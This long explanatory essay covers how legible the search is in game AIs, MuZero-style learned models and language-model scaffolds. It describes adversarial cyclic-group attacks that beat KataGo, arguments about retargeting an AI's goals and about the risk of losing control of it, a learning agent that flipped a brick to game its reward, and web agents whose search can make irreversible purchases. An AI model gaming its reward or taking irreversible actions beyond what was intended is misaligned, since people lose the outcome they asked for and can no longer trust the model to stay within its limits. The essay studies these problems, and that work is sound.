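KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-picked cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against a new KataGo network with 600 visits. After more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from Wu's programme and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Each row of the table shows a defended network against an adversary trained specifically to beat it:

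| Defended network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 KataGo visits | At 65,536 KataGo visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |

Each of these adversaries used at most 26 per cent of the computing that went into the network it attacked. All three still used cyclic groups, with variations in size, position and the stones inside the ring. A person would find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on some of them didn't reliably protect it against others.

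For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that this might teach it a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. They therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. A new adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. This adversary took more than four times as much computing as its victim, but the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, also won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. Convolution can't be the whole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program only faces opponents that play as it does.

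Some of the new attacks were much easier to counter with more search. One adversary beat the nine-round network in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another led the December 2023 network to give away two stones repeatedly and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate also fell as KataGo searched more. But Tseng and colleagues found that extra search improved the defended networks' results much more slowly against the strongest cyclic adversaries than against copies of the same networks with a fixed amount of search.

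### When the policy and the value disagree

Search can also hide mistakes when no one is attacking the program. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found many positions in which AlphaZero's policy and value contradict each other. The policy might give a high probability to a winning move while the value predicts a loss. This can happen because AlphaZero's loss function has no term that makes the two agree.

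Noughts and crosses (Tic-Tac-Toe) is small enough to check completely. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero until it played optimally against a perfect opponent, then compared its value output with the true result for every legal position. Many of the values were badly wrong, with a noticeable cluster of squared errors above 3.5. The largest possible squared error is 4, for predicting a certain loss in a won position. The errors were worst in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training.

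To measure the contradiction, they turned the values into a second policy. It looks one move ahead and favours moves that lead to high values:

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}},$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, valued for the player making the move. The misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_a \pi_p(a)\log\frac{\pi_p(a)}{\pi_v(a)}$ between the search's policy $\pi_p$ and this one, which is zero only if they are identical.

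The misalignment measure can be well above zero even when $\pi_p$ and the values agree on the best move. Suppose one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose, the values are exactly right, and $\pi_p$ always picks the winner. The formula gives the winning move a probability of only $e/(e+8e^{-1}) \approx 0.48$, so the misalignment is about 0.73. Comparing the measure between two training methods is therefore more informative than looking at a single value.

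Grupen and colleagues proposed a fix called VISA-VIS. During training, the program chooses some moves using the search and others using $\pi_v$, so it does well only if both are good. It also rotates or reflects each training position, or swaps its colours, and adds the version whose value differs most from the original's to the training data. Across noughts and crosses, a 4×4 version and Connect Four, VISA-VIS reduced misalignment by up to 76 per cent and average value error by up to 55 per cent.

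*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a later account of the method, reports that VISA-VIS also produced a policy network that played much better without search, though still not optimally. It also describes a version of AlphaZero trained on games that began from random legal positions, which let it see every position. This version's policy and value still disagreed a lot, so unfamiliar positions can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

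Grupen and colleagues suggest that contradictions like these may explain failures such as KataGo's. That's possible, but they didn't test it in Go. In the cyclic attacks, KataGo's policy and value often seem to be wrong together, which Grupen and colleagues' measure wouldn't count as misalignment.

Solved games can also reveal smaller failures, because the correct move is known. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero in Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a chocolate bar and try not to eat the poisoned corner. A Chomp position's Grundy number is 0 exactly when the player to move is losing, so a perfect player who can win always moves to a position whose Grundy number is 0. Ordinary AlphaZero played strongly in both games but couldn't consistently find these moves in Chomp or stay on the optimal line in Connect Four.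 Training its policy on a perfect player's moves made it perfect at Chomp and nearly perfect at Connect Four. The same training isn't possible in chess or Go, because nobody has a perfect player to copy.

### What the designed search made visible

Because people wrote KataGo's search, investigators could change it while leaving the network alone. They could switch it off, multiply the visits by a thousand, or return to the last position where KataGo could have won. This let Wang and colleagues trace the lost games to the network's misjudgement of rings and measure how much search was needed to overcome it. The passing error was even easier to deal with, as the first adversary lost all 1,600 test games after the team changed the code that allows a pass.

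KataGo's developer had already made similar repairs. Go networks struggle with ladders, the long capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned late, so KataGo calculates them with ordinary code and gives the network the result as an input. It does the same for liberties. These repairs work well, but only for known weaknesses.

To study the cyclic error inside the network, Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing one or two stones, which hardly affected the state of the game. KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically. In layer 26 of the network, a few channels (sets of numbers covering the whole board) responded very differently to the two positions, and the same channels had changed in a network trained to resist the attack. This narrows down where to look, though the error may begin in an earlier layer. Wu's unconfirmed explanation is that information travels round the ring and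 the network doesn't detect when it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as very safe.

Anyone reading the search code could have predicted that averaging would not remove an error shared by a whole branch, but not that rings would cause such an error. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it to analyse their games. Even so, Wang and colleagues learned of this weakness in Go programs only after training an adversary that exploited it.

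## What stays readable when the model of the world is learned, and can the goal be changed?

KataGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, so every node in its search tree is a position that an expert can set up on a board and judge. In MuZero, which learns its own model of the game, each node is a long list of numbers that a network has computed, so a log of the search is harder to read.

### A tree of vectors

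MuZero's representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a starting vector $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ and the prediction function $f$ then supply the reward, vector, policy and value at each step $k$ of an imagined line of actions:

$$(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The tree search begins at $s^0$ and runs both of these functions once for each node it adds.

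To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of a real game, encodes the observations at its start as a vector, and applies the dynamics function five times, once for each of the next five actions it took. At each step, training compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with how the game went on, and the predicted policy with the visit counts of the search at that point. Training never compares the vector with the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues remark that the agent can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

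AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses the real game only to get the legal moves in the current position. Further down the tree, its search can put a stone on an occupied point or carry on after somebody has won. This should do little harm if training works as intended, because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games and to keep predicting the final result once a game is over.

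An outsider can still reconstruct MuZero's choice from the visit counts. They can also see which moves lead to each node, and in Go they can play those moves out on a real board to see the resulting position. But MuZero computed the logged value from the node's vector, which may not accurately represent that position, or any legal position. For a robot in a kitchen, the outsider can't work out where a sequence of actions would really lead, because nobody has a rulebook that gives the true result of each action.

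### Right about value, wrong about everything else

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply a theory of models like this. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which values a state by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $r$ the next reward, $s'$ the next state, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, and $v$ any function that gives each state a number. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets, even if they differ in every other way.

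Suppose a robot stands next to a lamp that is either on or off. At each step it can press a button, which earns a reward of 1, or wait, which earns nothing. In reality, pressing switches the lamp and waiting leaves it alone. The robot's model has this the wrong way round:

| Lamp | Action | Reward | Real next state | Model's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Press | 1 | Off | On |
| On | Wait | 0 | On | Off |
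| Off | Press | 1 | On | Off |
| Off | Wait | 0 | Off | On |

The model predicts every reward correctly but gets the lamp's next state wrong every time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of always pressing satisfies $v = 1 + 0.9v$, so it is 10 in both reality and the model. The value of always waiting is 0 in both. Pressing forever is the best plan in both, so the robot does its job perfectly despite the model's errors about the lamp.

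The agreement does not hold for policies that depend on the lamp. If the robot presses when the lamp is on and waits when it is off, then starting from "on" it earns 1 and then nothing, but the model predicts 10. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left. In the lamp example, a function that gives both states the same number can't expose the error. Adding a function that is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" rules out every model with the wrong transitions, provided that the policies include always pressing and always waiting.

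A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), shows that planning in a model yields an optimal policy if the model gives the correct long-run value of every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that picks one definite action in each state. This holds even if the model's predictions are arbitrary for features that never affect value, such as the background of an image. If even one deterministic policy is left out, the guarantee fails, because that policy might be the best one.

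Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on this kind of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a model of this type a "task-relevant misspecification", which describes the lamp well. But MuZero trains on games played by its own policies, so the theory guarantees little about policies MuZero has never tried.

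### How good is MuZero's model?

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the total reward MuZero's learned model predicts for a given sequence of actions with the total reward the real game gives. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

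For the agent's own policy, the predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences and got steadily worse over longer ones. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data. The team then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

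The same pattern appeared when the team used a model from one stage of training to evaluate the agent's policy at another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the better policies that came later. This limits search, since a planner won't find a good policy if its model doesn't predict that the policy will do well.

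To see how much the model contributed to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with estimates from random play inside the model. They also replaced the policy prior with one that treated all actions equally. Planning then worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the real game in place of the model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy prior, planning did modestly better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never beat it in Breakout.

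The policy prior therefore serves a second purpose in MuZero. It keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate, as the team confirmed by measuring errors along simulated paths in Cart Pole. This matters for predicting the effect of a change. Flattening the prior would make the search slower and less focused in both AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero would still be using the correct rules, but MuZero's search would also reach places where its model is wrong, and nothing in the search code would indicate this.

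In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make the vectors readable by training MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that turns a vector back into a picture of the board or screen. They then ran the dynamics function for up to 20 steps and looked at the decoded pictures.

In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the decoded pictures stayed accurate for a few steps and had blurred by the 20th. In the Atari games, they soon showed small moving objects incorrectly. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't recover the ball even from a vector that the representation function had just produced from the real screen. The ball matters so much in Breakout that the vector presumably contains information about it that the decoder failed to extract. A blurred picture is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

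The decoded Gomoku tree contained illegal nodes, which MuZero's design allows. In one, a player put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded picture of that second node was blurry, but its value still correctly favoured Black, and in a larger test the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. The Tug of War agent did worse in the same situation, estimating that it still had some chance of winning after its base had fallen.

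Averaging partly explains how MuZero plays so well with a model that drifts. In Go, the predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging 15 or 30 successive values cancelled much of the error. In Pong, averaging made no real difference because the errors were mostly in the same direction, but they were also too small to matter. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but had no effect in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

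The original MuZero results fit this. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero kept up with a program using the real rules even when both searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly. They suspected the Atari models were less accurate. Board games, which supply most of the famous results, may be unusually easy to model.

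The version with a decoder was slightly stronger in both board games, better in Ms. Pacman, and slightly worse in Breakout and Pong. But adding the decoder also changes the vectors it is meant to reveal, because training rewards vectors that keep enough information to draw the screen. Ordinary MuZero's vectors may contain less of this information.

Other researchers have tied the vectors to what the model observes without generating images from them. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that the vectors MuZero predicts can drift away from those it computes when it observes the later state, and proposed two extra training terms to keep them close. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two. This makes the model more consistent with its own encoding of the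 world, but doesn't make either vector readable.

### One change of goal

The robot planners that use model-predictive control keep the goal in a separate formula, which scores the outcomes the learned model predicts. If the model predicts things people can name, such as positions and speeds, engineers can rewrite the formula while the robot is in use.

A hypothetical robot stands on square 5 of a corridor of 11 squares, numbered 0 to 10. It moves one square at a time and plans three steps ahead. Its goal has been to reach square 0, but its owner now wants it to reach square 10.

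Suppose first that the engineers wrote the cost as the squared distance between the target and the square where a plan ends. A plan of three steps left ends on square 2, and a plan of three steps right ends on square 8. With the target at 0, their costs are 4 and 64, so the robot goes left. If the engineers change that one number to 10, without retraining anything, the costs become 64 and 4, and the robot immediately turns round.

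Now suppose the robot has a design like AlphaZero's. It has an exact model of the corridor, receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and uses a value network to evaluate anything beyond three steps. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent, a perfectly trained network gives square $x$ a value of $0.9^x$ under the old goal. The engineers then change the reward so that only reaching square 10 earns it. The search can't reach either end from square 5, so the decision depends on the network. The network still gives 0.81 to square 2 and 0.43 to square 8, so the robot goes left.

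From square 7 onwards, the search reaches the new reward and the robot heads towards it. From any other square, the robot still follows the old goal, even though the reward has been changed in the code. A policy prior trained on the old goal would make this worse by steering the search left. Retraining would fix both networks, which would take moments in a corridor but could take millions of games in chess.

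The comparison slightly favours the written cost, because squared distance is an excellent guide in an empty corridor. If the written cost only recorded whether the robot had arrived, a three-step plan from square 5 would score the same in either direction. If a wall blocked the corridor and the way round began by going left, the distance formula would send the robot into the wall. Engineers use value networks because, for chess and many other tasks, nobody can write a formula that measures progress nearly as well.

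A model like MuZero's can also make the robot fail when the goal changes, as the lamp example shows. Suppose the owner stops rewarding presses and instead gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends with the lamp on. When the lamp is off, the model predicts that waiting will turn it on, so the robot waits and the lamp stays off. When the lamp is on, the model predicts that pressing will keep it on, so the robot presses and turns it off. The robot could get 1 at every step with a correct model, but with this one it gets nothing, even if the engineers write the new reward perfectly and the planner makes no mistakes.

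In a real MuZero agent, the engineers couldn't easily write the new reward, because no part of the vector is labelled "lamp" and training never required the vector to record whether the lamp was on. They would have to train a new reward predictor and possibly retrain the whole model.

Predicting observable states avoids the problem with the lamp, but it doesn't make changing the goal safe. The new goal may send the robot to places where its model has little data. He and colleagues tested unfamiliar actions in MuZero, but any learned model might have a similar weakness. A search through many plans also tends to pick ones that the model overrates, which is the optimiser's curse again.

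### Retargeting a search

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes something similar for networks that have learned to search by themselves, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find a network's internal search process and its internal concept for what they want, perhaps "what the user intends", then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

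The plan assumes that the network's concepts match human ones closely enough to use and that the network contains a search process whose target can be changed. If both hold, the plan would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because researchers would set the internal objective directly. They would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth doubts that the plan is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

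AlphaZero is a good test of how much rewiring a search to pursue a different target would achieve, because its search was designed and people already know where it is. Commenters on Wentworth's post argued largely about whether a search can keep its skill when its target changes.

The commenters used A* ("A star"), a standard algorithm for finding short routes, as their example. It repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest

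$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the distance covered so far and $h$ is a heuristic, an estimate of the distance still to go. One commenter objected that if an advanced AI worked this way, researchers would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and good heuristics are highly specific to both the setting and the goal.

A stale heuristic can make A* search in the wrong direction. In the corridor, A* starts at square 5 and the goal is at square 10. With the right heuristic, $h = 10 - x$, it visits only squares 5 to 10. With the heuristic for the old goal, $h = x$, it goes all the way left to square 0 before trying square 6, and ends up visiting all 11 squares. It still finds the goal, unlike the robot with the three-step search, because it keeps searching until it gets there. The wasted effort is trivial in a corridor, but it could make the search useless in a problem with billions of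 possible routes.

Wentworth replied that programs can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing a problem. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is a usable estimate for any start and any exit. The heuristic depends on the environment but takes the goal as an input, as $h = |x - \text{target}|$ would in the corridor. AlphaZero's value network, by contrast, has no input for the goal.

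The commenter then distinguished two designs that the discussion had been mixing up. In the first, the AI calls A* as a subroutine. It sets itself a useful subgoal, turns it into a search problem with a heuristic, runs A*, and acts on the answer. In the second, the whole AI is one A* search over plans for the whole world, with a single goal.

If A* is a subroutine, most of the alignment work is in the part of the system that formulates the subgoals, problem specifications and heuristics. Consider a delivery system in which a neural network chooses the van's destination and A* plans the route. A reader could fully explain from A*'s log why the van took the ring road to 14 High Street, but not why the network chose that address. Someone could change A*'s destination by hand, but the change would last only until the network next called A*.

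If the system is A* throughout, it has a definite goal to replace. But the commenter saw no reason for training to give such a system general heuristics, since it only ever has one goal and heuristics tailored to that goal would be more efficient.

Wentworth was thinking of roughly the subroutine design, in which a search calls itself to solve smaller problems. Researchers would retarget only the outermost call and let the system set its own subproblems. The commenter accepted that a trained program could have this structure and that retargeting it might work, but still expected real systems to depend more on skills tuned to their training. That seems right for AlphaZero, at least. Its outermost search is easy to find, but its skill is in networks trained for one goal.

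Another commenter gave the example of changing Stockfish's goal from winning to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any, so it is better read as keeping as many pawns as possible. The search would still run, but its specialised heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would all need recomputing. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process.

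The commenter concluded that a retargeted system might be much weaker than rivals that kept their original goals. Others thought this mattered less, either because the competition might not be that fierce or because a system general enough to be dangerous could also pursue a new goal reasonably well. None of them had experimental evidence. A simple experiment would be to change the reward in a trained AlphaZero program and measure how much strength at the new task can be recovered with more search alone, and how much requires retraining.

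### LeCun's fixed cost

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent that plans with a learned world model and is built from separate modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts what each sequence would lead to. A cost module scores the predictions, and the actor looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

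According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate "discomfort", including damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded rules of behaviour, and training can't change it. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. In later talks LeCun has called the built-in limits on behaviour "guardrail objectives". In a simplified form, the agent would choose actions that minimise

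$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(\hat{s}_t) + \hat{C}(\hat{s}_H),$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps, $c$ the intrinsic cost and $\hat{C}$ the critic's estimate of everything after step $H$.

People can read the objective in this design, and training can't replace it. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the written objective hardly enters the calculation for decisions in the middle of a game. But the agent in this design still depends on its critic for long-term consequences, as AlphaZero depends on its value network. The cost also includes terms for the current task, and when those change, a critic trained on earlier tasks may mislead the agent, just as the old value network misled the robot in the corridor.

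The intrinsic cost can also respond only to what the world model predicts. A rule against injuring people does nothing if the model doesn't predict the injury, or represents it in a way that the rule doesn't detect.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design could lead to controllable and kind AI only if somebody solves a hard problem with the intrinsic cost. He compares that module to innate human drives, such as the dislike of pain or the taste for sweet food. Engineers would have to write drives that made a very capable planner behave well, and nobody knows how. If they made human pain a cost, for example, the plan with the lowest cost might be to keep everyone sedated. Fixing the intrinsic cost would preserve a mistake like this as reliably as a good rule.

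A reader asked Byrnes how this differed from the whole alignment problem, since specifying human values is the central difficulty. Byrnes agreed that it didn't differ much, and thought LeCun's paper, which discusses alignment in only a couple of sentences, had made no progress on it.

LeCun treats AI safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe. Ivan Vendrov explains what this might involve by comparing the design to a self-driving car. Engineers can understand and debug the separate components fairly easily, but they need enormous and continuing investment to test how the components interact with one another and with varied surroundings. This view is more hopeful than Byrnes's, but it relies on testing as well as modular design. Readable modules help an investigator find a fault after it appears, but Vendrov worries about faults that no module has by itself. The analogy also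 assumes that engineers can test failures safely and try again, which would be hard with an agent capable enough to cause the harms that Byrnes has in mind.

H-JEPA, the type of world model in LeCun's proposal, predicts at several levels of abstraction. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by suggesting changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. It also argues that the design is worth studying even if nobody builds it, because finding flaws in such proposals is good practice for judging the alignment plans that AI systems will write.

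The robot planners of 2026 implement a small part of this kind of design. Engineers can give them a new goal by supplying a new picture. But the cost function that engineers write for them typically has no terms for damage or rules of behaviour, so their success at reaching the pictured goal is not evidence that anyone can write an intrinsic cost that would keep a more capable agent safe.

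## Is a language model inside a designed scaffold more legible?

A language model can describe each state of a search in ordinary words, so its search tree is much easier to read than MuZero's lists of numbers. A scaffold's log might contain the line "13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10", which anyone can check. But a trained network still supplies the scores that determine which branches the search keeps, and the words next to a score may not give the real reason for it.

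### One puzzle in a tree of thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a scaffold built around GPT-4 on the Game of 24. In this game, a player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once.

Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The scaffold first prompts GPT-4 for possible next steps, each of which combines two numbers into one. It then prompts GPT-4 to rate each candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, and collects three ratings per candidate. Ordinary code keeps the five best candidates. After two more rounds, only one number is left.

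Here are four possible first steps. The last column comes from trying every combination, which GPT-4 doesn't do:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* describes this scaffold as two modules, a generator and an evaluator. Each takes text and returns a probability distribution over possible replies. The search code is separate from both modules.

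The same paper interprets chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, as a greedy search guided by an unknown heuristic somewhere in the model's weights. On that view, Tree of Thoughts makes a hidden search visible by recording the alternatives and their ratings in a log. The interpretation is only an analogy, though, and the paper doesn't test whether models compare alternatives internally.

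On 100 fairly hard games, the scaffold solved 74 per cent, against 4 per cent for chain-of-thought prompting. About 60 per cent of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step. Part of the gap comes from the scaffold's many extra calls to the model. When chain-of-thought prompting got 100 attempts at each game and needed only one success, it solved 49 per cent.

Yao and colleagues argue that readable steps make a model's decisions easier to interpret. They are clearly right when the goal is to reconstruct what happened. If the model rated 4 + 9 = 13 "impossible" three times, an outsider can see exactly why the code dropped it. Some ratings also come with a proof, as when the model confirms that 5, 5 and 14 can reach 24 by writing out the sum. A rating of "impossible" is harder to justify, because a few failed attempts don't rule out the other combinations.

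The crossword experiment in "Tree of Thoughts" shows how an evaluator's mistakes can misdirect a search. The scaffold filled in five-by-five crosswords and abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 rated any remaining clue impossible to fill. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct answers because it didn't recognise rare words. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, results were worse overall, but the search reached the full solution of three puzzles that the pruning version couldn't solve within its 100-step limit.

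An investigator can dispute a written reason such as "this is a misspelling of agenda", but not a bare 0.62 from a value network, so this is a real improvement on AlphaZero. However, the language model's log is less complete than AlphaZero's, which lists every legal move with its prior, including the moves the search never tried. In the Game of 24, four different numbers allow 36 first steps (six pairs, with six ways to combine each), and the log doesn't record any step that GPT-4 doesn't propose.

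### Adding Monte Carlo tree search

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, describe a scaffold called RAP that uses MCTS. A single language model proposes actions, predicts what each action leads to and helps to score the result. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the model reads the current arrangement and an action such as "pick up the orange block", then describes what changes. The code chooses which branch to follow by the highest value of

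$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $w$ sets the weight of exploration. Unlike AlphaZero's rule, this one has no policy prior.

The model's initial action probabilities still matter, because they determine which actions enter the tree. On mathematical problems, RAP samples a few possible actions at each new node. If a good action has probability $p$ of appearing in one sample, and the samples are independent, $n$ samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 5$, that is 77 per cent. A longer search doesn't help at that node, because the code has already fixed the list of options. By contrast, AlphaZero would eventually try a move with a prior of 0.05.

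RAP solved an average of 64 per cent of Blocksworld problems that need two, four or six steps, while chain-of-thought prompting failed on almost all of them. RAP's log is easier to check than MuZero's because anyone who knows the rules can spot a mistake, such as the model predicting that a block is free when another block is on it.

The scores are less reassuring. One is the model's probability of answering "Yes" to the question "Is this reasoning step correct?" Another is the share of replies that agree when the model is asked for an answer several times. If nine replies out of ten contain the same wrong answer, that answer scores 0.9. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these systems, notes that RAP's evaluator is the same model as its policy. A gap in the model's knowledge can therefore lead it to produce a bad step and also to give that step a high score.

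Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaced the predicted states with real ones. Their scaffold, LATS, carries out each action, for instance by looking something up on Wikipedia, and records what comes back. Each new node $s$ then gets the value

$$V(s) = \lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s),$$

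where LM is a score that the model writes after reasoning about the attempt so far, and SC is higher for actions that the model proposed repeatedly. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

LATS also changes its own evaluator during a search. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to later prompts, including the scoring prompts. The same partial answer could therefore get different scores at the start and end of one search, even though the model's weights don't change. An outsider needs both the reflections in each prompt and the model's randomly sampled replies to reconstruct the choice.

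Zhou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of LATS one at a time and tested each version on 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The full system answered 63 per cent correctly. It answered 58 per cent correctly without reflections, 42 per cent with depth-first search in place of MCTS, and 37 per cent without the model's written score. The score affects the outcome, though the experiment can't show why any particular attempt scored well. LATS also received feedback from the benchmark on whether each final answer was right, which most users couldn't provide.

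### Searching on a live website

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) gives web agents a similar search. A typical task is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000 on a classified ads site. The code samples 20 actions from GPT-4o and keeps the five most frequent. The agent tries actions on the site itself and continues from whichever page looks most promising.

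To score a page, the scaffold shows GPT-4o the screenshots so far and asks whether the task has succeeded (1), failed (0), or not succeeded yet but is on track (0.5). It asks 20 times and averages the scores. If 8 replies report success, 6 report progress and 6 report failure, the page scores 0.55. The log contains 20 conflicting written explanations, and no single one accounts for the score.

Because the scorer is a separate part, the team could replace it and leave everything else alone. They compared several scorers on 200 tasks:

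| Scorer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement per page | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgements | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own test of success | 43.5% |

Even with a perfect test of success, the agent failed more than half the tasks. Those failures must come from somewhere else, such as the suggested actions or the limit of five actions per task. (The benchmark's test recognises only finished tasks, so a scorer that could also judge progress perfectly might do better still.)

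AlphaZero can try a move in its search tree without playing it, but a web agent finds out what a button does by pressing it, so its search has real consequences. Koh and colleagues return to an earlier page by resetting the simulated website and repeating the actions that led there, but an agent can't reset a real shop after placing an order. They suggest training a classifier to block actions that can't be undone. *WebOperator* (2025) separates safe actions from destructive ones and tests its route back to an earlier page in a second browser tab. An auditor has to read the abandoned branches too, because the agent may have bought something in one of them.

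### Goals written in English

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a much broader case for the legibility of scaffolds. In their account, a "language agent" is built around a language model and has one or more files that record its beliefs, goals, plans and observations in plain English. Program code determines how the model uses those files. They argue that people can therefore predict what the agent will do from its beliefs and goals, just as they predict each other's behaviour.

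Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents in 2023. Each agent has a written backstory and a growing list of memories. The language model rates how important the memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading the neighbours to vote for him, which a reader of his files could have predicted.

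Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that plain English also makes goals easier to specify. In an earlier experiment, Popov and colleagues wanted a learning agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. A designer could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and a good model would not interpret that as flipping the red brick over.

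Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that nobody can interpret the network that writes the plans, but they point out that nobody can read a person's neurons either, and we still explain people's actions by their reasons. Joseph Carlsmith estimates about a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe through loss of control, and they suggest that language agents might reduce this to 1.9 per cent, or even 0.05 per cent. These figures depend on how far they chose to lower three of Carlsmith's probabilities, so they reflect how strongly the two hold their view and are not further evidence for it.

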